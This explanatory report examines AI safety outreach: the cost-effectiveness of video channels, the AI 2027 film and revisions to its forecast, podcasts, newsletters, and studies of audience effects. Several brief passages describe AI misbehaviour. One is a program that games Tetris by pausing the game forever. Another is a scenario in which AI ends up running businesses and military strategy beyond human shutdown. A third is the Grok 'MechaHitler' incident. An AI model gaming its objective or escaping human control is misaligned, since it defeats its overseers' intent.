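| MechaHitler film in place of AI 2027 | 4 × 0.5 | 12 × 1 | 289 | 379 |
| Miles's own count of his minutes | 4 × 0.5 | 12 × 1 | 1,050 | 1,724 |

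Miles comes out ahead if you halve two weights that nobody measured, or if you judge AI in Context by its second film, which is reasonable if you want to know what the next $170,000 will buy. The last row uses a correction from Miles, who replied that Abramovitch had left out his Computerphile videos and estimated about 144 million minutes with them included. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in funding, though Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of his time. At $300,000, Miles's figure would rise to more than 5,700.

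Other people's weights differed by even more. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel, The Inside View, a combined quality of 0.2. Trazzi used the same three factors and got 2.7, more than thirteen times as much. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher with no channel in the ranking, also thought 0.2 was unreasonably low. Abramovitch and Chen expected such disagreement and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

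The audience weight also works against using public outreach to change who takes part in AI policy. Abramovitch explained the high value he gave Miles's technical viewers by noting that average income per person is about seven times as high in the United States as in the world, which could make an average American worth about seven times as much as an average person. That shortcut is sensible for a funder who wants to recruit researchers. But a film that reached care workers and shop assistants who had never had a say in AI policy would do more to change who takes part than one that reached the same number of software engineers, and it would still score lower.

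### Whether watch time is the right thing to count

Several readers objected to counting minutes at all. The programmer Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long film, although the film would total more minutes. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that someone's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's short TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had ever taken action because of a video less than a minute long. He thought watch time was an imperfect proxy for engagement.

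Abramovitch had written that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. In that case, Trazzi argued, the formula should drop minutes and multiply views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. A little-known channel that devoted a whole video to writing to lawmakers would then rank above much more popular films. Trazzi's own channels had done badly in the original ranking, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He also acknowledged that a film might be the first step in a career change that takes years, which a count of clicks in the following month would miss.

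A commenter named Lucia made a similar criticism and suggested tracking viewers after they watched, for example by counting clicks on careers advice or running surveys. Nobody has done this across the channels. Mox, the organisation where Chen was considering his fellowship, has already used the simpler measure to advertise a paid programme for creators, claiming that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, or "two hours of attention".

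### The missing caveats

Some viewers complained that the AI 2027 film was alarmist or too speculative. The most detailed complaint came from a reader of the December retrospective, who wrote that the film left out three caveats. The scenario rests on its authors' intuitions, so people who don't share them have no particular reason to accept its conclusions. Critics of the forecasting model say that its structure largely determines its results, whatever data goes into it. The forecast also relies on a graph by the evaluation group METR that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, and several researchers have criticised its methods.

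The same reader thought the film gave the impression that most experts agreed with AI 2027. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AI as generally capable as people. In a late 2023 survey, the typical researcher expected such AI to arrive decades later than it does in the scenario.

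80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have answered this complaint directly. Five months earlier, its launch newsletter had told subscribers that the film "highlights some criticisms and counterarguments", and had asked them to take the scenario seriously because of its authors' record. They do have a good record. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praised a 2021 forecast by the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and noted that his colleague Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research institute RAND. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write AI 2027.) A good record is a reason to listen to someone's intuitions, but viewers still need to know that they are intuitions. Lifland himself expected superhuman coding AI around 2030, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records, while the scenario has it in 2027, and the film could have said so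 in one sentence.

The channel's third film, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more open about disagreement. 80,000 Hours said the film covers where the team agrees and disagrees with the book, and includes interviews with a congressman, a former Trump adviser and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views. The team also felt that its first two films had approached their central message indirectly, and wanted to go through at least one whole argument for why people might lose control of AI.

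### AI 2027 in late 2026

The scenario makes dated predictions, so its authors can check them. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best AI model scored 74.5% on a standard coding test in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. The authors also listed the MechaHitler episode as a possible miss, because they had predicted that no more incidents that extreme would happen unless users provoked them, and users had only partly provoked Grok.

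Around that time Kokotajlo expected fully automated coding in about 2029, so people who watched the film that winter saw a timetable that its lead author now thought too fast. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's estimate had moved earlier, to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By August they put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Their biggest error was predicting that AI would become a much more prominent issue for the public. The survey they had chosen to track this showed no change, although they thought it had probably missed a real one.

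The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. A Chinese report on the findings, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's main estimate, which is that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined set of tests. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

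Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

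These results make the film's main claim look stronger than it did in July 2025, and the expert surveys its critic cited predate most of the evidence. The critic's complaint about intuition has held up better. The same authors moved their dates later and then earlier again within about a year and a half, and their newest forecast relies on a guess by METR. Experts also still disagree. Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with the AI researcher Ege Erdil in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Both thought serious planning was needed at either probability.

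### Who watched, and what they did

The team could easily count views and hours watched, but it acknowledged in its December retrospective that it had little reliable information about its audience or whether anyone acted differently after watching. It supposed that most viewers would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise, which is plausible for a film that spread through YouTube's recommendations. But it published no figures on viewers' age, sex, occupation or earlier interest in AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the film reached a new kind of person or just more people who already liked technology videos.

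The team also wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do. The AI 2027 film ends with a section on next steps and sends people to links for careers advice, courses and the campaign group ControlAI. One forum reader who followed the careers link soon after the launch found that three of the top five jobs were at companies building advanced AI. Staff replied that, at those companies, 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks can help with safety and excludes those that make AI more capable. A single count of "people who took action" would combine outcomes as different as starting a job in AI safety and writing to a lawmaker.

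Trazzi had suggested an easy first check: 80,000 Hours and ControlAI could say whether traffic to their sites rose after the film's first million views. Neither seems to have published an answer. 80,000 Hours did report in its March 2026 update that visits to its website fell in 2025, mainly because it had cut back on marketing. The film evidently didn't send enough visitors to make up for that, but the total doesn't show how many it did send.

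For the third film, the team tried to make the next steps clearer and built a web page for viewers who wanted more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. One commenter doubted that a general audience would follow the film and asked whether the team had tested it on one. The head of video, Messinger (2026), had said earlier that the team was still finding out whether it could make good videos and would think harder about the target audience later. Asked about the retrospective, Messinger called impact "the biggest open question for our team right now" and hoped to give a clearer answer within a quarter or two. Neither the March update nor Messinger's public comments up to late November 2026 include any figures on who watched the films or what they did afterwards.

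## Podcasts: from specialist interviews to general-audience shows

The AI 2027 film covers its scenario in about 40 minutes, while a podcast host can easily spend more than twice as long with one guest. *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, the *Future of Life Institute Podcast* and *The Cognitive Revolution* run such long interviews for people who already follow AI. 80,000 Hours invites academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers, and regular listeners pick up the field's vocabulary over many hours. 80,000 Hours has also put together a ten-episode crash course for newcomers, recommended in the notes for *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*.

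Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* is an interview show about business and self-improvement, and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein hosts a show on politics and ideas. Both already had audiences when AI became a regular subject, so in principle they can reach people who would never look for a podcast about AI.

Both kinds of show have covered New York's RAISE Act, a law that sets safety rules for the largest AI developers. Klein interviewed Alex Bores, the state assembly member who co-wrote it. For 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Sneha Revanur about the strategy of her advocacy group, Encode, which had campaigned for the law.

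### A pollster on a specialist show

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published Rob Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew Research Center. They talked for more than an hour and a half about three Pew reports on American attitudes to AI, which also drew on a survey of about 1,000 AI experts.

Wiblin starts with a sceptic's question: why care what the public thinks at this stage, when many people have hardly used AI? Yam answers that insiders have done most of the talking so far, and that policymakers want to know how worried their constituents are. Later Wiblin asks whether people feel this way about every new technology, and how Pew found its experts. (It took names from the programmes of about 20 AI conferences, so the sample was young, and 40% were students.)

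These are good questions, but they come from an insider. When Yam said that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, Wiblin asked, "Can that really be right?" Pew also found that 66% of people thought AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Wiblin wondered whether they would really object to a dating app that matched people by algorithm. Yam pointed out that the question never mentioned apps, and that Wiblin had thought of them because he was, by Pew's definition, an AI expert.

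The episode falls short of Yam's advice on plain language. Pew keeps "algorithmic bias" out of its questions, and Yam suspects that even "data" would puzzle her retired aunt. But Wiblin mentions "recursively self-improving AI" with little explanation. Nobody defines AI until more than an hour in, when Yam quotes Pew's definition for respondents: AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures.

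The conversation briefly turns to regulation. In Pew's survey, 58% of the public worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Yet neither the public nor the experts had much confidence in government or industry to regulate it. Yam also reports that 75% of the experts thought AI designers took men's views into account at least somewhat well, while 44% thought so about women's views.

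Nobody on the episode argues for or against a particular rule. Wiblin expresses some of the industry's optimism, partly from his own experience of working with AI, and Yam sticks to the survey results. Wiblin asks listeners only to read Pew's reports. Someone who heard the whole interview would know a lot about public opinion on AI rules, but not how to share their own opinion with a lawmaker.

### A candidate and a computer scientist on general shows

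The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) came out in April, while Bores was running for Congress in New York City. Klein opens with an ad attacking Bores for his old job at the data company Palantir and asks who paid for it. The money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) whose large donors include a co-founder of Palantir. Listeners can find this strange without knowing anything about AI. Klein then says the group wants to punish anyone who regulates the industry, and by that point listeners have a reason to care about a state law on AI.

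Klein often asks for the explanation a listener would want. When Bores says Palantir used to believe in "data integration" rather than AI, Klein asks him to describe the difference. Bores explains that AI analyses data, but somebody first has to gather and organise it, which was the hard part. When Bores says he learned to stand up for working people, Klein tells him to be specific.

The biography takes time, though. Bores describes a picket line he joined as a child, a student campaign against Nike and five years at Palantir before Klein reaches the RAISE Act. Even then, he asks about the philosophy behind the law before asking what it does. The delay might lose listeners who came for the law, but probably not those who came for the politics.

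Klein is tough on Bores's personal record, confronting him with a Bloomberg story that questioned his account of why he left Palantir and letting him answer it. Klein is much less neutral about AI rules. In his introduction, he describes the super PAC's motives in his own hostile words and leaves out the reasons someone might have for opposing state AI laws. He also says he doesn't want to live in the world the group is trying to create.

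In the notes for the episode, The Ezra Klein Show links to Bores's AI policy framework for Congress, recommends three books and invites listeners to email the show. These notes are more useful to someone who wants to read further than to someone who wants to write to a lawmaker. Listeners in the district could also vote. Bores lost the Democratic primary (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*), but millions of dollars came into the race, so the result is very weak evidence about the effect of one podcast.

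Bartlett's show took a more alarming approach in December 2025, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell appeared on an episode titled *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The rest of the title includes a warning that 2030 might be "the point of no return". The chapters follow a newcomer's questions well. "What Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?" comes near the start, before the forecasts, and later chapters cover why companies don't stop if there is an extinction risk, whether people could just pull the plug, and whether China would win if the West stopped.

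Russell answers those objections, so listeners hear the opposing view only in questions to an expert who disagrees with it. Another chapter is called "Experts Agree on Extinction Risk", although experts disagree about how large the risk is.

Unlike Wiblin's interview, this one has a chapter on "What Can We Do to Help?". Shortform's summary of the episode, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), reports that Russell considers public engagement with policymakers crucial. But the chapter is third from last in a list of 44 entries, so people who stop listening early won't hear it.

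### How much of an episode people hear

Outsiders can't easily find out how many people that is. YouTube shows view counts to everyone, but audio platforms mostly share their figures with the people who make a show, and a download doesn't prove anybody listened. Politicians who go on podcasts have the same problem. Campaigns & Elections' *Candidates Flocked to Podcasts in 2025, Analysis Shows* relied on estimates from Edison Research, which cover a show's weekly national reach, not its audience for a single episode or in a single state.

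Abramovitch and Chen ranked AI safety channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, but the results depend heavily on how missing data is estimated. Where creators hadn't supplied figures, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Michaël Trazzi replied that viewers watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos on average, but only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. He therefore thought the estimate for podcasts was about three times too high.

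A hypothetical two-hour episode with 100,000 views would be watched for about 4 million minutes in total if viewers watched 33% of it on average, and for 1.4 million minutes if they watched 12%. An average of 12% is about 14 minutes per view, but everybody could have left after 14 minutes, or one viewer in eight could have stayed to the end while the rest left at once. The difference matters to a producer because in the first case nobody reaches a call to action in the closing minutes. Bartlett's viewers may well be more patient than Trazzi's, but Bartlett would have lost nothing by putting Russell's advice nearer the start.

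Trazzi found a bigger mistake in the entry for the *Future of Life Institute Podcast*. Abramovitch had credited it with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast's own playlist had only about 1 million. Trazzi added that some podcasts in the ranking had paid to promote their episodes, and he suggested checking for this by comparing likes with views. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he estimated was 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video.

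The ranking can also underrate a show. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, gave Abramovitch his YouTube data but suggested that he gets more engagement from people who only listen. The ranking counted the show's full cost, about $750,000 over two years, but not those listeners. The show still ranked well because sponsors and YouTube had brought in about $500,000.

### Who listens

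Podcast listeners as a whole look politically mixed. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats engage with podcasts* found in 2023 that 46% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had listened to one in the past year. 2025 data from Webster in *The Politics of What We Listen To* show that 32% of monthly listeners called themselves liberal, 33% moderate and 30% conservative. Audiences for particular genres are less balanced, with conservatives outnumbering liberals by about seven points for business podcasts and liberals leading by 19 points for shows about television and film.

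People who pick partisan shows differ even from others in their own party. In a Gallup analysis of 2025 data, reported by Semafor, 71% of listeners to influencers on the left strongly backed the right to peaceful protest, compared with 49% of all Democrats.

There is little public data on who listens to the five AI-related shows, so it's hard to say whether Bartlett or Klein reaches a different audience from Wiblin. The best data on any single show cover *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the most popular American interview podcast. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of people who let a research company track what they watched and heard on YouTube and Spotify between 2023 and 2025. The table gives each group's share of the hours.

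| Creator or outlet | Men | People aged 19–28 | Men aged 19–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Rogan | 83% | 17% | 15% |
| MeidasTouch (liberal commentary) | 46% | 2% | 2% |
| MSNBC | 54% | 7% | 4% |
| Fox News | 67% | 10% | 9% |
| All political and news channels | 64% | 12% | 9% |

According to the paper's introduction, young men account for nearly 90% of Rogan's audience time, but in the tables their share is 15%. The higher figure is the share of men among his young listeners. A guest who discussed AI only on Rogan's show would still be talking mostly to men. A campaign to bring more women into AI policy would have to choose other shows, however large Rogan's audience was.

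### Listening and taking part

Surveys have linked podcast use to political participation for more than a decade. Chadha, Avila and Gil de Zúñiga (2012), in *Listening In*, found that Americans who used podcasts for news took part in politics more, after controlling for other differences. *News Podcast Use, Press Freedom, and Political Participation* (2023) extended the finding to 38 countries and traced part of the link to people discussing the news online.

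The researchers in the second study write that podcast use directly affects participation, but a survey of this kind can't rule out self-selection. YouGov's *Podcasts emerge as key platforms for political engagement*, published after the 2024 American election, reports that 39% of weekly listeners said they always vote in primaries, and describes listeners as more engaged than the general population. They could easily have been voting in primaries before they started listening to podcasts.

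More participation isn't necessarily better informed. *From Podcasts to Protests*, a survey of 797 American adults by Rasul, Ahmed and colleagues, found that people who got news from podcasts outside the mainstream were more likely to believe and share misinformation. According to a summary of the study in *Podcasts as a Medium for Participation in Collective Action* (2025), believing and sharing misinformation was in turn associated with more contentious forms of participation. A podcast that overstated what an AI system had done might also prompt many people to write letters.

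In a Pew Research Center (2023) survey, 36% of podcast listeners said they had tried a lifestyle change, such as a workout routine, because of a podcast. Fewer said a podcast had led them to engage with a political cause. These figures rely on listeners' own accounts of what influenced them, but they suggest that podcasters find it easier to get people to change their lifestyle than to act politically.

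To show that a podcast changes behaviour, researchers need some people to listen more for reasons that have nothing to do with their politics. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025) randomly assigned people to follow particular creators. Ash and colleagues instead used mixed martial arts events held by the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), for which Rogan is a commentator. When the UFC holds an event in a city, young men nearby start listening to him more. The researchers compared how young men's choice of party primary changed after these events with how it changed for women and older men in the same places.

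Rogan favoured Bernie Sanders in 2016 and 2020 but Donald Trump in 2024. After UFC events, young men's voting moved towards the Democrats by about 1.5 percentage points in the Sanders primaries, relative to the other groups, and towards the Republicans by about 2.5 points in the Trump primaries. If the fights themselves made young men more conservative, their voting should have moved towards the Republicans in the Sanders primaries too. The researchers also found no such pattern after boxing matches or NASCAR races.

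This is much better evidence of cause than the surveys, but it isn't evidence that podcasts get people to take part. The sample includes only people who voted in a Democratic or Republican primary, so the study can show which primary they chose but not whether anyone voted who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The size of the effect is also a bit surprising. In the tracking data, a UFC event raised a young man's chance of hearing or watching Rogan on a given day by just under half a percentage point for 150 days, or less than one extra day of Rogan per young man. To move 2.5 men in every hundred, ten of them might each have to tune in on seven more days, and a quarter of those ten would have to switch party. That's possible for a host people like, but it is a lot of persuasion. The tracking may have missed some listening, or the events may also have affected votes in other ways.

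### Whether a trusted host reaches people who avoid politics

PsyPost sets out the case for putting politics on entertainment shows. Listeners come to feel they know the host, so they trust what they hear. A show that mixes policy with comedy also reaches people who might otherwise ignore politics.

The evidence supports the first part fairly well. In Pew's 2023 survey, nearly nine in ten people who heard news on podcasts expected it to be accurate. Podcasters also mix politics with entertainment. Ash and colleagues found both in 43% of talk-show episodes, compared with 17% of cable news episodes. Only about 8% of Rogan's talk had a political slant, but someone listening for the comedians would still hear some politics.

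*Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026) supports this with an analysis of 36,659 episodes from 2024. The researchers found that people chose shows more by their taste for masculine or feminine content than by ideology, and that men and women then heard different political messages on shows that weren't about politics. But they concluded that podcasts accounted for only a small part of the growing gap between young men's and young women's votes.

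The evidence that these listeners avoid political news is weaker. Young men in the tracking panel spent almost five times as long with Rogan as with Fox News, but some of them may follow politics closely elsewhere. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to find people who say they avoid the news, check which podcasts they listen to, and see whether they later vote or write to anyone.

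AI interviews also differ from the passing remarks that make the argument plausible. A Rogan fan can't easily skip two minutes of politics in the middle of a conversation about fighting, but Bartlett's listeners could see from the title that Russell would talk about AI and pick another episode. Klein's show is about politics, so he is unlikely to reach many people who avoid the subject. He probably reached people who follow elections and had never thought about AI rules, because he presented the episode as a story about money in a congressional race.

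## Newsletters: who they are written for and who reads them

Newsletter subscribers sign up once and then get every issue by email, including those on topics few people would click on, such as Senate procedure, whereas podcast listeners choose each episode, often by its title. Newsletters on AI safety and policy differ a lot in how much prior knowledge they require.

The *AI Safety Newsletter* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is written for the broadest audience. CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocates safety standards, introduces the newsletter with the words "No technical background required" and also publishes it as audio, usually about ten minutes long. Transformer, edited by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, is for "decision makers". The other two newsletters compared here are defined by their subject matter. According to *Media channels*, a directory of AI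 safety media updated in March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes AI research in Import AI, and the Future of Life Institute's EU AI Act Newsletter covers only that law.

| Newsletter | Publisher | How often | Whom it probably suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter | CAIS | Every two weeks since July 2026 | Newcomers who want the main news explained |
| Transformer | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | A weekly briefing, plus one or two articles | People who make AI policy or follow it closely |
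| Import AI | Jack Clark | Weekly | People who keep up with AI research |
| EU AI Act Newsletter | Future of Life Institute | Every two weeks | People who need to follow the Act |

Technical readers recommend Import AI to each other. In *Recommendations*, Ruder lists it for subscribers to NLP News, his newsletter on language technology, and describes it as "based on detailed analysis of cutting-edge research". People would only think of subscribing to the EU AI Act Newsletter if they already knew that the Act existed. By contrast, when CAIS covered the EU's new code of practice for AI companies in July 2025, it first explained when the EU had adopted the Act and which uses of AI it bans.

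The publishers also have interests of their own. Clark's company does some of the research that the writer of a newsletter like his has to judge. CAIS regularly covers its own papers and campaigns. In November 2026, for example, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* on a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, and said that CAIS had led it. Transformer is editorially independent of the Tarbell Center, but Hashim used to be head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is part of a movement that has supported much of the work on AI safety.

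### One White House framework in two newsletters

In early August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large AI companies to settle how the government would deal with their most advanced models. The meeting produced a voluntary framework, which the government did not publish. Two days after the meeting, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the framework was kept private.

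The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* put the framework second, after new details about OpenAI's AI agents and a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers learn from the introduction that the framework is meant to evaluate what the most advanced AI systems can do, that the White House isn't releasing it, and that the issue will cover responses to that decision. The lead story begins with a recap of the previous issue's report on the agents, which helps anyone who missed it.

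Transformer made the framework its main story and put a verdict in the headline, *A secret AI framework won’t work*. The article opens with the joke that the framework had "done the impossible" by uniting both sides of the debate on AI regulation. This opening is livelier than the CAIS newsletter's, but readers only get the joke if they know who the two sides are and how rarely they agree.

The larger obstacle to taking part was that people weren't allowed to read the document, so they couldn't comment on its wording. Neither newsletter could do much about this. People could still write to a member of Congress and ask for the document's release.

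### What the reader has to know already

The difference is easier to see in October, when both newsletters covered the White House's next steps. In late September, President Trump had published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by six AI companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's name for AI in general. Four days earlier, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had listed the administration's new "Super Intelligence Force" among the week's main news and named its leader, but had not explained the term. A newcomer could easily think the group deals only with superhuman AI.

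Hashim's main story that week covers seven legislative proposals in about 400 words. Hashim uses "preemption" (a federal law overriding state laws) three times without defining it, although the whole dispute over one of the bills depends on it. Hashim also assumes that readers know what a lame-duck session is (the weeks after an election when the old Congress still sits). By contrast, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in its summaries of 2025 issues, explains in half a sentence that the Byrd Rule keeps policy provisions out of budget bills. It introduces a bill on AI companies' liability by describing how a person harmed by a product can normally sue the company that sold it, while Hashim calls a later bill "liability-focused" without explaining the term.

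This brevity is meant for readers like a Senate aide, who doesn't need preemption explained and would probably stop reading a newsletter that explained it every Friday. The aide would learn that many Democrats consider the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat, a nonstarter, and that party leaders resent the Democrat for bypassing them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also sometimes fails to explain a term. In a June 2026 issue, it warned that attackers might get hold of an AI's "weights", without saying that these are the numbers a model learns in training.

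Neither approach automatically tells people how to take part. Hashim ends the story by predicting that none of the bills will pass in 2026, and includes no call to action. But someone who already knew how to lobby could use the story, because Hashim names the senator who would chair the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate and describes what she wants. Hiscott and Hendrycks give beginners more guidance. Their October issue presents a free online course on AI safety and Team Human, a new movement that demands an international agreement to slow down AI. Taking a course or joining a movement is a reasonable first step, though neither gets an opinion to an official by a particular date.

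### Following a bill and catching a deadline

A newsletter's main advantage over a video is that its publisher can correct and continue the story for the same readers. CAIS did this in 2025 with the attempt to stop American states from regulating AI:

- On May 20, it reported that members of Congress had proposed to prohibit state AI laws.
- On July 3, it explained how the Senate had removed a weaker version, which would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, by 99 votes to 1.
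- On December 2, it reported that politicians were trying again.
- On December 17, it covered an executive order in which Trump used federal funding and enforcement against state laws.

Somebody who watched a video about the July vote might still believe that the states had won. Subscribers to the newsletter learned in December that they hadn't, and also had six weeks between the first two issues to write to a senator. Transformer follows events even more closely. A week after Hashim and Irwin reported the launch of the Super Intelligence Force, their *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) covered its first meeting, at which the Force commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned one official to set up an incident reporting system.

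A newsletter can also announce a consultation while there is time to respond, if it comes out often enough. If an agency opened a 30-day comment period just after an issue went out, subscribers to a weekly newsletter would have about 23 days left when the next issue arrived, and subscribers to a fortnightly one about 16. A monthly newsletter might miss the whole period. The CAIS newsletter would have missed such a period between its issues of October 29 and December 2, 2025, which were 34 days apart. Since July 2026 it has come out every second Tuesday. 80,000 Hours took about nine weeks to make its film about AI 2027, so a film like that could not announce a 30-day comment period unless the team knew the dates long in advance.

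Publishers don't seem to use this advantage much. The Center for AI Safety's summaries of its newsletter issues from May to December 2025 contain one deadline, for applications to the center's own course. On March 31, 2025, the center covered a federal request for information, but the story was about what AI companies had already replied. That is useful for understanding who influences policy, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted to reply too.

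A newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) came closer. In November 2025, CSET (2025) reported that the government was asking for views on a programme to export American AI, and described some of the questions, such as how companies should form consortia. This helps readers judge whether they have anything to contribute. Most members of the public would probably decide they didn't, since the government had addressed the request to industry.

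### Who subscribes

Transformer has published the most useful figures. In a notice from around April 2026, it reported more than 11,000 subscribers, with "particular expansion in DC" since a relaunch the previous September, and set a target of more than 20,000 by the end of the year. The notice doesn't include the number of subscribers in Washington or what they do there, so the expansion could include students at Washington universities as well as lobbyists and congressional aides.

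An audience of 11,000 could be plenty for a publication aimed at decision-makers. It is small next to the more than 500,000 subscribers who got the 80,000 Hours email about its first film, or the readership of more than 200,000 that Ruder's page lists for Ahead of AI, a newsletter for machine-learning researchers and practitioners. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because some people subscribe without reading and others read forwarded copies.

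It is unclear who reads the other three newsletters, or how many people do. *Media channels* gives no subscriber numbers for any of them. On the newsletters' websites, the CAIS issues from June to November 2026 have between 16 and 56 likes each, while three Transformer issues from September and October have between three and seven. This doesn't show that CAIS has several times as many readers, because most people who read a newsletter in their inbox never visit the website to like it.

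CAIS would learn the most from a survey of its subscribers' jobs and earlier interest in AI. It writes its newsletter for people without a technical background, but there is no public evidence yet that they are the ones who subscribe. Its readers could just as well be researchers who want the week's policy news in plain English.

### Insiders, or a wider public through them

Newsletters arguably serve mainly people who are already in the debate. Transformer began as a private weekly summary. In the post that introduced it to the public, Hashim said it had gone to hundreds of AI professionals, including powerful people in government, academia and nonprofits. It still draws heavily on that group. Four of the six people quoted in "The Discourse", a section of the October 9 issue, worked at a leading AI company or had just left one. One of them, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, complains that too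 many people in AI safety "read the same stuff and have the same groups of friends", and so make the same mistakes. Hashim and Irwin deserve credit for printing this criticism, though many of the people it describes presumably read Transformer already.

The opposing view is that a newsletter doesn't need outsiders among its subscribers. A journalist who reads it can take the debate to newspaper readers who would never subscribe to anything about AI, and a legislative aide who reads it may help a lawmaker ask better questions at a hearing. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, September 2026) mentions that Hashim had criticised Trump's AI policy in The Guardian that week. The Guardian article put his argument in front of general readers, although he might have written it without having a newsletter.

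The argument about aides is also plausible, but it concerns how well informed insiders are. An aide who understands preemption may make better use of a constituent's letter. But the aide may also choose whom to invite to a hearing from the names that regularly appear in the newsletter, so that the same people are heard more often.

The argument about journalists is more about which people take part in AI policy than how many, and some invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose 50 of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers are journalists, and each writes one article because of the newsletter, for 20,000 readers. If one in 10,000 of those million readers writes to a lawmaker, they send 100 letters. If 1% of the subscribers also write, they send another 110. The two groups are almost the same size, but most of the subscribers who write would already follow AI policy, while most of the journalists'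 readers who write probably wouldn't.

All of this depends on the journalists writing something they would not have written anyway, which seems unlikely for a big story. Nolan had her own sources on the White House framework within two days, while CAIS, whose previous issue had come out on the day of the meeting, covered it two weeks later. Transformer's October issue also links to reporting by Axios, Politico and The Wall Street Journal, so newsletters get a good deal of their information from journalists. The indirect route is more believable for a minor bill or an obscure consultation that no newspaper has a reporter on, where a few extra letters would also be most noticeable.

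## Four studies of what exposure does to opinion and action

People who make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI seldom publish evidence of what their audiences think or do afterwards. Researchers can collect it by presenting such material to people and then asking them questions. Three studies did this with warnings about AI in short texts, news headlines and a public talk. In a fourth, researchers encouraged young Americans to follow social media creators for more than four months. That study was about politics in general, but the researchers also checked whether people voted, protested or took part in other ways.

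### Four short texts and 100 readers

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues that AI companies won't slow down unless a mass movement forces governments to step in. Wilson had found friends and family hard to convince that AI could cause a catastrophe, and wanted to know which arguments work best. In a pilot study, 100 people in the United States each read one of four texts, which Wilson handed out at random:

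- "Experts" cites a survey of AI researchers and an open letter that called for a pause in AI development.
- "Literal goals" explains that an AI may follow its instructions to the letter and miss their point. One example is a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.
- "The eight-year-old" compares humanity to a child who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest applicants from flatterers and schemers.
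- "Gradual loss of control" is a story set over several years. Companies fix each round of AI accidents and give AI more work, until it runs businesses and military strategy and nobody can turn it off.

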